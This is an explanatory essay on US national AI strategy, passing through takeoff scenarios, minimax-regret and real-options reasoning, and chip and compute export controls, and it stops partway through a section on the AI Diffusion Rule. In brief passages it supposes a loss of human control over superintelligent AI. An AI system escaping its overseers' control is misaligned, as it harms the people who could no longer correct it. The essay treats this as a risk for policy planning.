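# Strategies for national AI competition that hold up across timeline and takeoff scenarios

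## Why the best strategy depends on how fast AI advances

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for how its country will build, use, sell and guard artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main competitors. Most strategies under debate are for the United States, because American companies make the strongest models and design the most advanced chips, which gives Washington technology it can sell or withhold.

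A frontier-first strategy prioritizes having the most capable AI and expects wide use to follow. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.) An adoption-first strategy prioritizes wide use of the country's AI, at home and abroad, and accepts a smaller lead in capability, or none.

Either way, the country needs compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI runs on, or the amount of calculation they provide. Developers use it for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A government seeking a lead will want as much compute as possible at home, held by its own laboratories, while one seeking foreign customers may have to let some of it go abroad.

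How good either choice looks depends on forecasts about AI timelines and takeoff. Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Takeoff is the period of progress after AI becomes able to do much of AI research itself, which could last months (a fast takeoff) or many years (a slow one).

### What a lead is worth at different speeds

The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which better models use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently to do AI research, and that research yields still better models. If the loop runs long enough before it stops, the world might get something like ten years of progress in six months. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this scenario in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion, though he doubted that it would happen soon.

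That would be a twentyfold speed-up, so a three-month lead would be equivalent to five years of progress at the ordinary pace, which might be enough to break through a rival's cyber defences. The gap may not last, because a follower with enough chips enters the loop three months later. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can turn it into a permanent advantage before the follower catches up, and only if the follower cannot steal the result. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the laboratories should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of the takeoff.

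Exporting chips looks risky in a fast takeoff. Whoever gains control of a large data centre abroad could use it to run AI systems that do AI research, while the revenue and goodwill from the sale will have had only months to build up.

Now suppose that progress is gradual and copying is easy. Rivals match each new model within months, perhaps by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A three-month lead then lasts only until the next round of releases. More lasting advantages take longer to build. They include customers who would find it hard to switch, technical standards written around one country's products, and firms and ministries that have learned to use the technology well. Withholding chips in this scenario loses sales and sends buyers to a competitor, and the rival catches up anyway. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and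 Tal Feldman make a similar distinction in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the contest is more about spreading American systems abroad if catching up is easy, and that a government should put more weight on defending its lead if catching up is hard.

Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently, though people often conflate them. AI could match people at most intellectual work in 2028 and then improve steadily for a decade, limited by the supply of chips or by experiments that take time to run. The countries that put it to work fastest would probably gain most, so in this case a short timeline would favour adoption. If a fast takeoff came in 2040 instead, the chips that American firms sold in 2026 would be obsolete by then, and the profits from them might have paid for the compute that mattered. A forecast of early AI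 therefore justifies putting the frontier first only if the feedback loop also occurs and copying is hard.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

People in Washington already fall into groups based on these beliefs. Drawing on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, Winter-Levy (2024) describes three strategies for American AI exports in *The AI Export Dilemma*. Winter-Levy warns that the groupings are crude and that one person may favour different strategies for chips and for software.

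A strategy of control keeps the best chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of close allies. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. The group would include Britain, Australia and probably Japan, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Supporters tend to expect dramatic breakthroughs to arrive abruptly within a few years, so they consider almost any delay to a rival worthwhile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in a widely read memo of June 2024. If AI is about to become the main tool of strategic competition, the location of a data centre becomes a security question, because a host government could steal from it or seize it on the eve of a breakthrough. Winter-Levy compares this risk to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Some supporters also favour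 control for safety reasons, because each extra country at the frontier makes it harder for any of them to slow down and test.

A diffusion strategy means selling AI technology widely and quickly. Its supporters include American business interests and analysts who expect AI to spread through economies over decades, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. These analysts point out that whoever enters a market first in cloud computing and AI software has an advantage. They also doubt that export controls hold anyone back for long. They argue that British bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British manufacturers, and that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow.

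Under a leverage strategy, the United States trades access to its chips for concessions. In a narrow version, which Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have supported, buyers would have to protect model weights from theft and report AI incidents. In a broad version, Washington could demand any concession it wants, such as distance from the Chinese firm Huawei, a vote at the United Nations or a military base.

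Supporters of leverage, the strategy of trading access to American technology for concessions, need a forecast of AI progress to decide what to ask for, even though their case for bargaining now assumes only that the technology is scarce and will be less so once China makes more chips. Winter-Levy notes that a government that underrates its bargaining position may give away a major strategic technology for minor concessions, while one that overrates it loses the deal, and some influence, to China. How strong that position is depends on how powerful AI will be, and how soon. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences to equip its partnership with G42, an Emirati technology company, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials had used the delay as proof that the Americans were unreliable.

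### A marathon, or a lead by 2028

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case for putting adoption first. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their whole economies. He wrote that the United States is preparing for the wrong race, because national security circles expect a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) that someone will win in the next few years.

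Ding laid out this historical argument in an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026). AI is a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through every industry, and the benefits of such technologies arrive late. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had become the biggest user of electricity. Even in America, productivity rose only four decades after the first dynamo, because other inventions, such as the steam turbine, had to come first. Ding would therefore judge progress by whether a small business in Iowa, or in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai, can use what the laboratories invent, rather than by counting star laboratories and highly cited papers.

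Ding uses "diffusion" to mean a largely domestic process, while Winter-Levy uses it to mean an export policy. The two often go together, but a government could spend heavily on training its own workforce and still refuse to sell chips to the Gulf.

This argument relies mostly on the comparison with electricity, which may not hold. A dynamo could not install itself or teach a factory how to use it, and no earlier general-purpose technology could do the research that improved it. If AI agents can do much of the work of fitting AI into a business, the four decades electricity took are a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. But a hospital or a tax office would still have to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and better models may not make that quick.

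*2028* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the strongest recent statement of the frontier-first view. It describes two futures. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead with a growing lead. In the other, the United States has not acted, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply.

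The first future relies on a version of the feedback loop. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms. Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as models take over more of the research, turning an advantage in compute into an advantage in algorithms and then a durable lead. It also disputes that AI must spread slowly, at least for weapons, because a government that controls a model with a new military ability could field that ability in "weeks, not years".

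Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it asks for, which include curbs on its Chinese competitors' chips, a crackdown on the copying of its products and government help for American AI exports. That does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine its premises carefully. The main premise, shared by both scenarios, is that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028. Anthropic offers no third scenario in which the technology comes late or the loop stalls, so the paper does not show what downsides its policies would have if the forecast were wrong.

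The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. It lists intelligence (the capability of the models), domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience as fronts in the competition, and concedes that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI better. But Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it thinks better models lead to more adoption and exports, whereas Ding sees the ability to spread a technology as a separate national skill, which a country can lack while leading in invention. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the competition as both a sprint and a marathon, and weighs whatever a country gains against the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

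### Forecasts and how they have fared

As of October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier that year he had expected it in three to five years, although accounts of his previous figures vary. Kanchwala also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who projected in January 2025 that AI would surpass almost everyone at almost every task within two to three years.

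Company leaders have predicted AI progress better than one might guess, given their obvious reasons to sound confident. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Extending that pattern to Hassabis's window, which Todd does not do, gives AGI somewhere between 2028 and 2035.

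Some forecasts were far off. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

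Short-term forecasts have been less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with the results and found most of them close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's forecasts improved after a correction in late 2025, so adding a fixed allowance for past pessimism could now lead to overestimates.

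Informed people disagree widely about how fast takeoff will be. In the discussion Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Erdil put it at 10 to 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

The best direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models. A doubling is far less than a twentyfold speed-up,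 but whether each speed-up leads to the next matters more. If it does, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Todd's scorecard also gives Ding's side some support. The frontier has moved much faster than forecasters expected, and they were badly wrong about mathematics, but the wider economy has changed at roughly the pace they predicted. They were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Most predicted that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI help at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

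Governments cannot count on a clear signal that a takeoff has begun, and more data may not show how fast AI is advancing in time for them to act. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

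## How to test a strategy against several futures

A government has to decide who may buy chips this year without knowing which scenario it is in. It could plan only for the scenario that looks most likely, or look for a strategy that does tolerably well in several. Methods for the second approach come from statistics, finance and military planning, and a few people have begun to apply them to AI.

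### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman build their framework on three questions. Will AI progress to superintelligence, which would far outpace people and could improve itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning it excels at some tasks, does poorly at others and eventually hits limits? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate others' inventions cheaply? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman sketch an American strategy for each.

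| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Suggested US strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise to reach and secure the frontier first; tighten chip controls; talk to China about losing control of AI |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, slow down where safety needs it, share access selectively |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively while strengthening cyber and biological defences |
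| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences; invest in robotics and exports |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing for the long run; spread AI early; keep chip controls |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity; export with care |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Compete for customers abroad, perhaps by releasing safe models openly |
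| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default, as in the contest over 5G mobile networks |

The advice on chip controls varies widely. In World One, Washington should tighten them "to the limits of enforceability". In World Seven, they achieve little and might even hurt American firms competing for customers, because China would copy the technology anyway. In World Three, their value depends on why copying is easy. Controls are useless if China has built a good alternative to American chips, but they still delay China somewhat if its laboratories copy by distillation or theft.

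Policymakers would begin with a base case, the world they consider most likely, and check whether each proposed policy makes sense there. Then they would look at the worlds in which the United States is most exposed, such as World One, and ask what could prevent or soften the worst outcomes, however unlikely those worlds seem. Finally, they would keep the strategy fitted to the base case but hedge by identifying which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if the base case were wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and the level of Chinese investment, and revise the odds of each world.

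Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give a historical reason for the second step. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's foreign policy. Officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events but mostly had not planned for the most difficult form those forces could take. Planning for a bad case is easy to confuse with choosing a whole strategy to suit it, which is a much larger commitment.

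The framework has a gap because its first question covers how far AI will go, but barely covers when or how fast. Superintelligence falls in the same four worlds whether it arrives over fifteen years of steady improvement or in six months, although the earlier comparison of fast and slow takeoffs suggests quite different export policies for the two. A plateau that lasts until 2035 and then ends would start in one world and finish in another. Sullivan and Feldman partly allow for this by treating the axes as spectrums if necessary and expecting to redraw the matrix as evidence comes in.

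A Brookings commentary, *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent* (2026), shows how people can use the framework selectively. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". The commentary, published in February, used Sullivan and Feldman's first question to argue that progress had plateaued and strict controls therefore no longer made much sense, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem seven months later.

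Even a plateau would not have been enough to justify the conclusion. In World Five, AI is bounded but chip controls remain valuable because copying is hard. The commentary's argument therefore also required copying to be easy. As evidence, it noted that the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba had built strong open-weight models despite the controls, and that another, Zhipu, had produced a good coding model using only Chinese chips. But it based its policy on its base case alone and did not assess how the exported chips would harm the United States if the forecast was wrong.

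### Measuring regret

Sullivan and Feldman give no rule for weighing a modest loss in a likely world against a disaster in an unlikely one. Decision theorists have proposed several. The most relevant one here uses the idea of regret, which is the gap between what a strategy yields in a scenario and what the best strategy for that scenario would have yielded. If w(c, s) is the payoff of strategy c in scenario s, then

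regret of c in s = (highest payoff that any available strategy achieves in s) − w(c, s)

The minimax-regret rule selects the strategy whose largest regret across all the scenarios is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule but did not endorse it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses this rule alongside the maximin criterion, which Abraham Wald studied in 1950. Maximin selects the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. It works poorly when one scenario is dreadful whatever the government does, because small differences within that scenario then determine the choice. Regret counts only the part of a loss that a better decision would have avoided.

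Neither rule needs probabilities, which helps when informed people disagree so widely about takeoff. Minimax regret also guarantees a limit on how far the chosen strategy can fall short of the alternatives. If its largest regret is 15, no other strategy on the list could have beaten it by more than 15 in any scenario considered.

This example compares three national strategies, using **numbers invented for illustration**. A government can sprint, which means keeping its chips at home and putting all its resources into frontier AI. It can export fully, selling chips and models to almost anyone. Or it can hedge by keeping frontier training at home and selling foreigners access to the resulting models. The table gives payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

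| Strategy | Fast takeoff | Gradual, hard copying | Gradual, easy copying | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 90 (0) | 60 (10) | 35 (50) | 50 |
| Full export | 30 (60) | 70 (0) | 85 (0) | 60 |
| Hedge | 75 (15) | 65 (5) | 70 (15) | 15 |

The hedge is not the best strategy in any scenario, but it is never more than 15 points behind the best one. If progress turns out to be gradual and copying easy, a government that sprinted ends up 50 points behind where exporting would have put it. If takeoff turns out to be fast, a government that exported fully ends up 60 points behind the best strategy.

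Many governments would rather use whatever they know about the odds. Call the probability of a fast takeoff p, and split the remaining probability equally between the two gradual scenarios. The expected payoffs are then:

- sprint: 47.5 + 42.5p
- full export: 77.5 − 47.5p
- hedge: 67.5 + 7.5p

The hedge has the highest expected payoff when p is between about 18% and 57%. Full export is best below that range, and the sprint is best above it. With these payoffs, an official who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and one who puts it at 55% would both choose the hedge.

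The range depends on the equal split. The hedge is best only between 10% and 25% if all the remaining probability goes to hard copying, and between 25% and 70% if it all goes to easy copying. So an official who is sure about takeoff speed can still choose wrongly by misjudging how fast rivals copy.

The hedge does well here largely because it yields 75 in a fast takeoff. That figure assumes, among other things, that foreign customers cannot turn the computing they rent into a rival frontier project and that Washington can cut them off in time. If these assumptions fail and the hedge yields only 40, its largest regret rises to 50, equal to the sprint's. It also no longer has the best expected payoff at any value of p, however the remaining probability is divided. Full export then has the best expected payoff if p is below one third, and the sprint does if p is above one third.

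The rules also start to give different answers. Maximin still selects the broken hedge, since its worst outcome is 40 and the others' are 35 and 30. If the hedge yielded 45, minimax regret would select it too, even though no value of p would give it the highest expected payoff. With the equal split, the hedge can have the highest expected payoff only if it yields more than 50 in a fast takeoff. A strategy can therefore look safe under a cautious rule but still be a poor compromise that gives up most of the sprint's benefits without gaining enough of those from exports.

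### Searching for the conditions of failure

Real strategies face more than three scenarios. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy, where the uncertainty includes which model of the world is right. It calculated each candidate policy's regret under 100 model structures and chose the policy whose largest regret was smallest. Allowing for the chance that the model was wrong favoured faster emissions cuts.

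Researchers at RAND developed a related method, robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It also uses many simulated futures, but its main purpose is to find out what makes a plan fail, so that planners can change it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. First, decision-makers state their goals, their options and what they are unsure of. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions. Next, they use statistical tools to identify the conditions the failed runs share. Finally, the decision-makers either revise the plan and test it again or decide that a fix isn't worthwhile.

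Their clearest example is a water agency in southern California, which in 2005 had written a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if its total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate. It failed in about 120. Only one combination of conditions caused these failures: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the aquifers, and climate change cut imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

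The planners then tested a version in which the agency made the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand, and acted if the gap grew too large. That change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to 30. With some extra recycling and storage, the number fell to 25, and the agency adopted that version.

A hedged AI strategy might have a similar weakness. A fast takeoff and the use of American chips for training abroad may each do little harm without the other. The damage might occur only if takeoff is fast, a customer can redirect its chips and the government is slow to respond. If so, removing any one of these conditions would protect the strategy, and preventing the misuse of chips is easier than predicting takeoff speed.

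In another of RAND's cases, the decisive assumption was political. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee saved money over most of the plausible range. Forecasts about AI policy also depend on assumptions about how governments will behave, for example that a president would cut off an ally's data centres in a crisis.

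Nobody seems to have done a full study of this kind for national AI strategy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends building a model that think tanks could share and adapt, and its author knew of no one building one. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, could leave its chip factories intact, destroyed or without staff, and the effects of each outcome would depend on what Washington had stockpiled and whether European suppliers cooperated. A few hand-written scenarios would miss most of these combinations.

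RAND has instead had people play out AI crises. Its team ran 52 two-hour exercises based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven. Exercises like these can show where officials hesitate or lack a plan. But they averaged fewer than six runs per scenario, too few for the kind of statistical search that identified the water plan's weakness.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody has a model of takeoff comparable to the water agency's reasonable model of rainfall, aquifers and demand. RAND's researchers would reply that they do not need an accurate model, because they use it to work out what follows from each assumption rather than to predict. That is fair, but they cannot find a cause of failure that nobody put into the model, however many times they run it.

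Timing is also a problem. An agency can check its water supply every five years because aquifers change slowly, but a fast takeoff might leave a government only months. According to the LessWrong proposal, when everyone involved has reason to keep information secret, a warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests preparing the responses in advance. AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Comparing the plans could then reveal where two of them clash, or where each side is waiting for the other to move. To discourage empty promises, participants might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own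 trigger was met. Mengesha's main concern is accidents and misuse, but the same registry could hold plans for cutting off foreign access. Mengesha acknowledges that setting the triggers would be hard, because false alarms would damage trust in the system and missed warnings would let the harm build up.

### What the ability to change course is worth

A plan that includes later corrections is useful only if the corrections are still possible when they are needed. Economists analyse this using real options, where an option is the ability, but not the duty, to take or reverse a step later, once more is known. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory it cannot resell gives up the chance to wait to see whether demand appears. An expected profit is therefore not enough to justify building now, because waiting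 might be worth more.

The same reasoning applies to exports. A government cannot take back a chip once it has sold it, while it can cancel a cloud service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outright chip sale earns 10 in every scenario but does 40 of damage in a fast takeoff, when the buyer uses the chips against the seller's interests. A revocable service earns only 7, because customers pay less for something they might lose. In a fast takeoff the government cancels it, which limits the damage to 12. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected payoffs are:

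- chip sale: 10 − 40p
- revocable service: 7 − 12p

With the service, the government gives up 3 to be able to reverse its decision, and saves 28 if it needs to. The service has the higher expected payoff once p exceeds 3/28, or about 11%. At a probability of 20%, the sale still has a positive expected payoff of 2, so an official who compared it only with doing nothing would approve it, even though the service has an expected payoff of 4.6. Above about 58%, neither is worth offering.

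This assumes that the government acts in time. If it does so in only half of all fast takeoffs, and otherwise suffers the full damage of 40, the service beats the sale only when p is above about 21%. When the ability to revoke works only half the time, a fast takeoff must be twice as likely to justify the same sacrifice.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about how companies adopt AI, passes on a useful warning that not every decision made in stages is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make then. A revocable cloud service could lack any of these. The host government might seize the data centre, the customer might have copied a model before losing access, or the US government might never be willing to cut off an ally that hosts its military bases.

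The same paper compares deploying a technology immediately, waiting, and running a small pilot. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing, while a pilot uses some resources but leaves the company better able to use the technology later. A government could likewise use a limited export programme to find out whether its monitoring works before much depends on it.

The most explicit use of this reasoning in AI policy is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which argues that governments should avoid heavy rules now but prepare to regulate well if they have to. Governments would collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire experts. This takes years, so it cannot wait until the danger is obvious. The paper also argues for rules that officials can update. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more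 than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing a threshold written into the statute would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have changed one set by regulation.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5% chance of improving how transformative AI arrives would justify the cost. That goes further than their evidence. Options have a finite value, as the arithmetic for the cloud service shows, and reasoning from enormous stakes could justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping. Their more modest claim, that most of what they propose is cheap and would burden companies very little, is easier to accept. They also recognise that preparation would be largely redundant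 if AI stalled, and insufficient if serious dangers were already appearing.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, extend the idea to national strategy as a whole. They argue that the United States should avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many choices open as possible for afterwards. It should not aim to win the race or try to slow it.

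But competition makes waiting less valuable. The usual real-options model assumes that one firm faces an uncertain market and that the opportunity will still be there next year. If a rival can take the opportunity first, the loss from waiting may exceed the value of the information gained. A government may even rush out an AI system it expects to do more harm than good, simply because it thinks its rival will do the same.

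### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Changing the invented payoffs changes the answers, as the broken hedge showed. The people who supply the payoffs tend to have a favourite strategy, and a table of numbers can make their preferences look like calculations. Publishing the payoff at which the choice would change is more honest than defending a single figure. In the first example, analysts could then argue about whether the hedge would yield more than 50 in a fast takeoff.

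The results also depend on which scenarios the table leaves out. The sprint scores 90 in a fast takeoff on the assumption that the United States stays in control of what it builds. If it did not, the score could be far below zero. Sullivan and Feldman expect that once superintelligence is clearly within reach, their matrix may need a new axis for whether it is beneficial or dangerous.

Leaving out an option can also change which strategy minimax regret selects, even if the rule would have rejected that option. Suppose we add to the table a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Sullivan and Feldman consider for World One, and that it yields 150 in a fast takeoff and nothing in either gradual scenario. Its largest regret is 85, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best possible result in a fast takeoff from 90 to 150, which raises the hedge's largest regret to 75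 and the sprint's to 60, so the rule now selects the sprint. Under expected value, adding an option changes the choice only if the new option is the best one. With minimax regret, the list of options therefore needs as much care as the list of scenarios. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six basic strategies, twice as many as the table contains.

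Rivals respond to strategies as well. In the eight worlds, whether China is racing is a fact to discover, yet Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. World Two would turn into World One just as the American strategy for World Two succeeded. Customers who fear a cut-off also look for other suppliers, so a service that is easy to revoke may earn less each year.

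A strategy can also change the odds that officials used to choose it. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 30% under the hedge, but a sprint would raise it to 50% by putting more money and chips into AI research. The sprint's expected payoff then rises from about 60 to 69, almost level with the hedge's 70. The whole gain comes from making a fast takeoff more likely, which is the scenario in which the sprint does best but also the one some people would regard as the most dangerous of the three. Chip controls could shift the odds in either direction. They make copying harder as long as China lacks good chips of its own, but they also give China a stronger reason to develop them.

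## Keeping frontier computing at home while selling access abroad

Several real proposals for the United States closely resemble the hedge in the invented payoff table, which kept frontier training at home and sold foreigners access to the results. In these proposals, the largest chip clusters stay on American soil, under American law and out of reach of foreign governments. Foreign customers buy access to finished models, or enough compute to run their own AI services but too little to compete at the frontier. The United States earns export income if progress is gradual, and already has the most important machines at home if takeoff is fast.

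"Access" can mean several things, though, and some are much easier to withdraw than others.

### What the buyer controls and what the seller can take back

A country can export AI in four main ways. It can sell model access, where a customer's software sends requests to a model running on the seller's machines. It can also rent out compute, sell chips, or hand over model weights.

| Export | What the buyer controls | What the seller can take back |
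| --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Its own requests and what it does with the answers | All future use, within minutes |
| Rented compute | Which software runs, including models of its own | Future use of the chips, but nothing the customer has already copied out |
| Chips | The machines, and who else may use them | Very little, beyond refusing repairs, updates and the next order |
| Model weights | A complete model, to run, alter or copy | Nothing |

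Real deals mix these forms. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out that companies often run their models close to foreign customers to cut delays or satisfy local data laws. A Saudi bank might buy only model access, but the weights and chips would both be in Saudi Arabia, where someone could steal them. So a government that wants to keep frontier computing at home has to consider where the model runs as well as what the customer buys.

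How much control the US government has over rented compute depends largely on who operates the data centre. It can order an American cloud company to drop a customer, but it would have to persuade or threaten a Malaysian one. Chip sales are a little easier to reverse than they look, because chips age. If the seller stops deliveries, the buyer falls behind within a few years, which helps somewhat in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one.

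American export law long covered only physical shipments and downloads. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for Chinese companies.

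### A compute gap as a time gap

In *Global Compute and National Security*, Janet Egan (2025) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes keeping the most capable compute under American control and supplying partners around the world with "subfrontier" amounts. The Gulf states would get secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in compute. Brazil and India would get tailored agreements. Washington would also help partners obtain useful AI applications, so that they have less reason to want their own frontier clusters.

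Egan thinks restriction alone would eventually defeat itself. China has put nearly $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund, and even close American allies have begun asking for compute that the United States does not control. Selling them something now would reduce the demand for alternatives.

How much protection does the lower level give? Egan cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months, as algorithms improve. That makes it possible to turn a gap in compute into a gap in time. Suppose a partner's largest cluster is r times smaller than the largest American one and does not grow, and that the partner learns each new method as it appears. It could then train the equivalent of today's best American model after about 8 × log₂(r) months:

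- a twofold gap gives 8 months
- a tenfold gap gives 27 months
- a hundredfold gap gives 53 months

These figures are rough and depend on the pace of research. If the halving time has since fallen to four months, each delay is half as long. A partner that cannot learn American methods would take longer. But the formula does show that what counts as "subfrontier" changes over time. A cluster that is safely behind this year may be able to train this year's frontier model before the end of the next presidential term, so officials would have to keep deciding how large a gap they want.

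### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to write a two-level system into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Almost all other countries were in a middle tier that could buy chips under conditions.

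Heim told ChinaTalk that a buyer in a middle-tier country needed little more than a notification to order fewer than about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, then a leading AI chip. Larger orders, he said, needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 H100s. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule set the cap at 790 million TPP (total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations), and a country could double it by signing an agreement with Washington.

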